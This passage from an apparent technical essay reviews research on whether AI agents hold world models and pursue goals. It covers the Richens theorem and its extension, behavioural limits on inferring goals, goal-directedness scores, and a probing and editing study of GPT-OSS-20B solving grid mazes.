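The agent's actions would depend on the outcome's value even if it were only continuing a pattern learned from stories in which people stop collecting worthless things. This dependence doesn't show whether the agent chooses its actions by comparing outcomes internally. To test that, the investigator would have to find the internal state that represents the value of blue tokens, edit it without changing the prompt, and check whether the taxi changes course. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, it may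 compare the outcomes in the text, so she should run the test with and without that step.

### What general competence implies

The compass suggests that a system can reach goals without consulting a model of the world. There is a limit to how far this can go. In a proof about idealised agents, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume the following:

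- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees the current state, and it does not choose at random.
- Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach A, then move on, then be at B", or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
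- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. The theorem says that one can work out an estimate p̂ of it from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

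For p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.0145 at depth 2,001. With a failure rate of one half, the bound at depth 21 rises to about 0.205. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate knowledge, even if they often fail.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose traffic often blocks the street from A to B, so that the action "on" moves a taxi from A to B with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at A. The investigator sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can start with "back" and then get through at most k times in ten attempts at the street, or start with "on" and then get through more than k times in ten. The agent can't influence the traffic, so it does best to bet on the more likely outcome, and its first move shows which one it chose.

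| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | on |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | on |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | back |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | back |

The investigator raises k until the first move changes. Here it changes at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the error grows with δ. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole environment. The proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals.

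Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions because each failed some goals completely, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle deeper goals.

The result provably does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. To reach B in one step, an agent needs to know that "on" is the best move, but not whether it works 70 per cent of the time or 20. Nobody can work out anything about the probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

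The theorem doesn't establish evaluation. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a world model exists in the agent's policy (the rule that gives its action for each goal and history), not that the agent uses the model to plan. System 1, for example, never used the accurate street plan contained in its table of routes. An agent with a stored answer to every bet would satisfy the theorem without planning. No realistic system could store answers to all goals of great depth, but that is because of memory limits, which the theorem leaves out.

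The theorem's premise is also demanding. The Manhattan network accepts only destinations as goals, so nobody can ask it to get through a junction at most seven times out of ten. A language model accepts any goal that someone can write down, so the theorem is more relevant to it, but only to the extent that the model succeeds at long sequences of subgoals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may see its surroundings imperfectly or not at all, and it may act at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that decided every bet by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. The proof also works with simpler goals, which offer a choice between just two sequences.

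Extending the theorem to hidden surroundings makes it look less like a result about steering. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can use all its knowledge to choose the right first move and then wander at random. With no time limit, it will eventually make all its attempts at the street, so it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Stating the goals in terms of what the agent sees might also make it false, because an agent that sees nothing useful could then be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

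### What behaviour reveals about goals

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning works out what to do from a goal and a model of the world. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the world. Their theorem recovers the model of the world from the agent's goals and behaviour. Each method needs two of the three, but someone watching an unfamiliar AI system may know only its behaviour.

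Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how little we can learn from an agent's observed behaviour about what it will do in a new setting. They assume that the agent picks the action with the best expected result according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the setting where people have observed it.

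In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called P and Q, and its goal is the patient's health. After training, doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything that anyone has observed, including how blood pressure and recovery go together:

| Setting | Recover with P | Recover with Q | Choice |
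|---|---|---|---|
| Training, by either model | 40% | 60% | Q |
| With the added drug, by the first model | 20% | 80% | Q |
| With the added drug, by the second model | 80% | 40% | P |

Even with unlimited records from training, an observer who knows the goal can't tell which treatment the system will choose. The observer can be sure only that the system expects Q to be at most 0.4 worse than P, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference.

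The guarantee is weaker if the observer is also unsure of the goal. Suppose the system has learned to pursue its own notion of health, and counts the patient as healthy in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the medical records show recovery. Q could then be up to 0.64 worse than P by the system's own standard. Without any assumption about how the two notions of health relate, the bound is 1, which excludes nothing. Good behaviour in training is compatible with almost any goal unless we assume something about what the system learned to value. Observing the system in more settings narrows the range of possible goals.

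These limits apply to predictions about new settings. Within a known setting, behaviour can still provide evidence of fit, and researchers have tried to measure how much. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the measure is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal:

score = average of log(probability under the best goal-based prediction) − log(probability under random choice)

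The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives that direction a probability of 80 per cent. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random choice, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always goes the other way, because avoiding the cheese that reliably isn't chance either.

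The score depends on which outcomes the investigator thinks to measure. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system without randomness gets the top score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model against its own text would be pointless. They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will score at least as high for the nearer one, which makes it hard to separate means from ends. For example, a rat that presses a lever for pellets will score at least as high for making pellets drop into the tray as for eating them. Devaluing the pellets would separate the two. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods for examining a system's internals might identify its goals better, once those methods are mature enough.

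Another problem is that failure may reflect a lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one experiment, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the models could measure them as often as they liked with a noisy instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model's towers average 16, and its measuring skill, tested separately, would have allowed 17. The model then scores 0.5, because it gained one of the two centimetres over random that its skill allowed.

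None of the eight models tested in spring 2025 was clearly fully goal-directed at this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models' ranking was roughly the same across four kinds of task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model.

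A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, a goal that would compete with careful measurement. The score also measures only fit, not how a model chooses its actions.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal representations. It studies OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moves through small mazes towards a goal square. The prompt shows the whole maze as a grid of symbols, and the model reasons briefly before each move. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, with ten grids per combination and ten runs per grid.

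The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. These results support fit and are some behavioural evidence of persistence, since a habit of moving right and down would stop working on a rotated grid.

In a second set of grids, the researchers added keys:

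- When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.
- When there was a key but no door, it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but collected the useless key in 17 per cent. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 per cent were towards the key.
- When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key.

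The grids without a door come close to a contingency test, because removing the door breaks the link between the key and the goal without retraining the model. In 83 per cent of runs the model left the key alone, as an agent that weighs outcomes should. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the other runs reflect an association from training, since keys usually help players progress in games. But the prompt also explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door, so the instructions may have caused some of the attraction to the key. Running the same grids without that explanation would help separate the effects of training and the prompt.

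### The map behind the moves

Arghal and colleagues tested how the model represented the maze, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to take these activations and the coordinates of one square, and to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open space. Classifying every square produced a map. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70 per cent of the time. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe.

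The paper concludes that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but its linear probe could hardly have succeeded. The probe had to check whether the square's coordinates matched the position encoded in the activations, and no linear function can do this, just as none could work out the junction from the taxi logs. The probe would fail even if the activations encoded the agent's row directly. A fairer test would be a linear probe that predicts the agent's row and column from the activations alone.

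The map was blurred, with the probe tending to mark several squares around the true position as "agent" or "goal", and it often missed walls. But the probe's best guess for either position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The map's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the maze with information about the next move.

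They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map. For each step, they worked out the optimal moves on the real grid and on the decoded one:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
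| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure needs a baseline, however, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. A wrong move will therefore quite often be right on a map that misplaces the agent or the goal at random. The reverse comparison also weakens the inference. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. If the model used the decoded map to choose its moves, they should match that map better than the real grid, but at every grid size they matched it slightly worse.

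Arghal and colleagues reply that reducing a blurred map to one best guess loses information. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the map accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But every added candidate makes more moves count as correct, so some of this improvement would occur even with a useless map.

### Plans and edits

A model can represent the maze without having planned a route, so they also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves, all at once, from the activations at three tokens. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from after it. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning worked better. With these, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per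 cent for random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes through a grid are far from random. A decoder could often correctly predict "right, right, down" from only the rough direction of the goal, even if the model stored no sequence of moves. A better control would predict the moves from the decoded positions of the agent and goal, then test whether adding the activations improves the prediction.

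The edits were the most important test and the least successful. The researchers built pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and so required different moves. They copied activations at one of three layers from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. In 456 attempts, this never changed the move. Copying activations at all layers at once did change it, but only when the researchers copied them at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the last token before the answer.

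We can learn little from the edits that worked. Replacing the activations at every layer for the tokens that describe the grid is nearly the same as showing the model another grid, and doing so just before the answer is nearly the same as inserting the answer. Neither edit identifies a map that the model uses between processing the grid and answering. The failed edits don't rule out such a map, since the Othello network also restored a disc from earlier positions after an edit at a single layer. An obvious next step would be to edit several neighbouring layers at once, as the Othello researchers did.

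| Criterion | Evidence from the maze study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Agent and goal to within about two squares, walls poorly | Partly met |
| Relational match | The probe received each square's coordinates, so the layout of the map is not evidence; no test of transitions | Not shown |
| Use | Single-layer edits had no effect; edits to all layers say little | Not shown |
| Success dependence | Many wrong moves fit the decoded map, but no edits made the map better or worse | Suggestive |
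| Offline use | Some upcoming moves are decodable, mainly the first few | Weak |
| Reuse across tasks | The model handled keys and doors, but nobody tested whether it used the same map | Untested |

Of the four claims about goals, fit is well supported and persistence has support from behaviour. Encoding is half established, because a probe can find the goal's location but no edit to that location alone has redirected the model. Evaluation remains open. The evidence of persistence comes from fully visible mazes and may not extend to tasks that require memory. In preliminary trials with hidden squares, GPT-OSS-20B walked into known dead ends, and the more capable GPT-5.1 Thinking retraced its steps needlessly.

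### Evidence of planning in other networks

Other researchers have looked for plans in systems where edits work better. Arghal and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of game-playing networks. One, by Thomas Bush and others, examines planning that emerged in a network trained without a built-in model of its environment. The other, by Mohammad Taufeeque and others, studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sokoban is a good place to look for evaluation because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. A network that always pushed boxes toward the nearest marked square would soon make the puzzle unsolvable, so one that plays well must somehow account for consequences, whether by looking ahead or by having learned which positions to avoid.

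For language models, they cite work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, also from 2025, as evidence that a model can choose later words before writing the words that lead up to them. The couplet experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a similar effect, since replacing the planned rhyme changed an earlier word in the line. This is better evidence than a decoded sequence of moves because it comes from an intervention.

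Choosing a rhyme in advance is evidence of encoding, but not of evaluation. The rhyme is a target, like the taxi's destination, and the model may reach it without comparing alternatives. Evidence of evaluation would require at least two candidate endings in the activations, each with its own predicted result. An experimenter could then make one result less valuable, for instance by editing the model's representation of what the poem should convey, and check whether the model switches to the other ending before writing any of the line.
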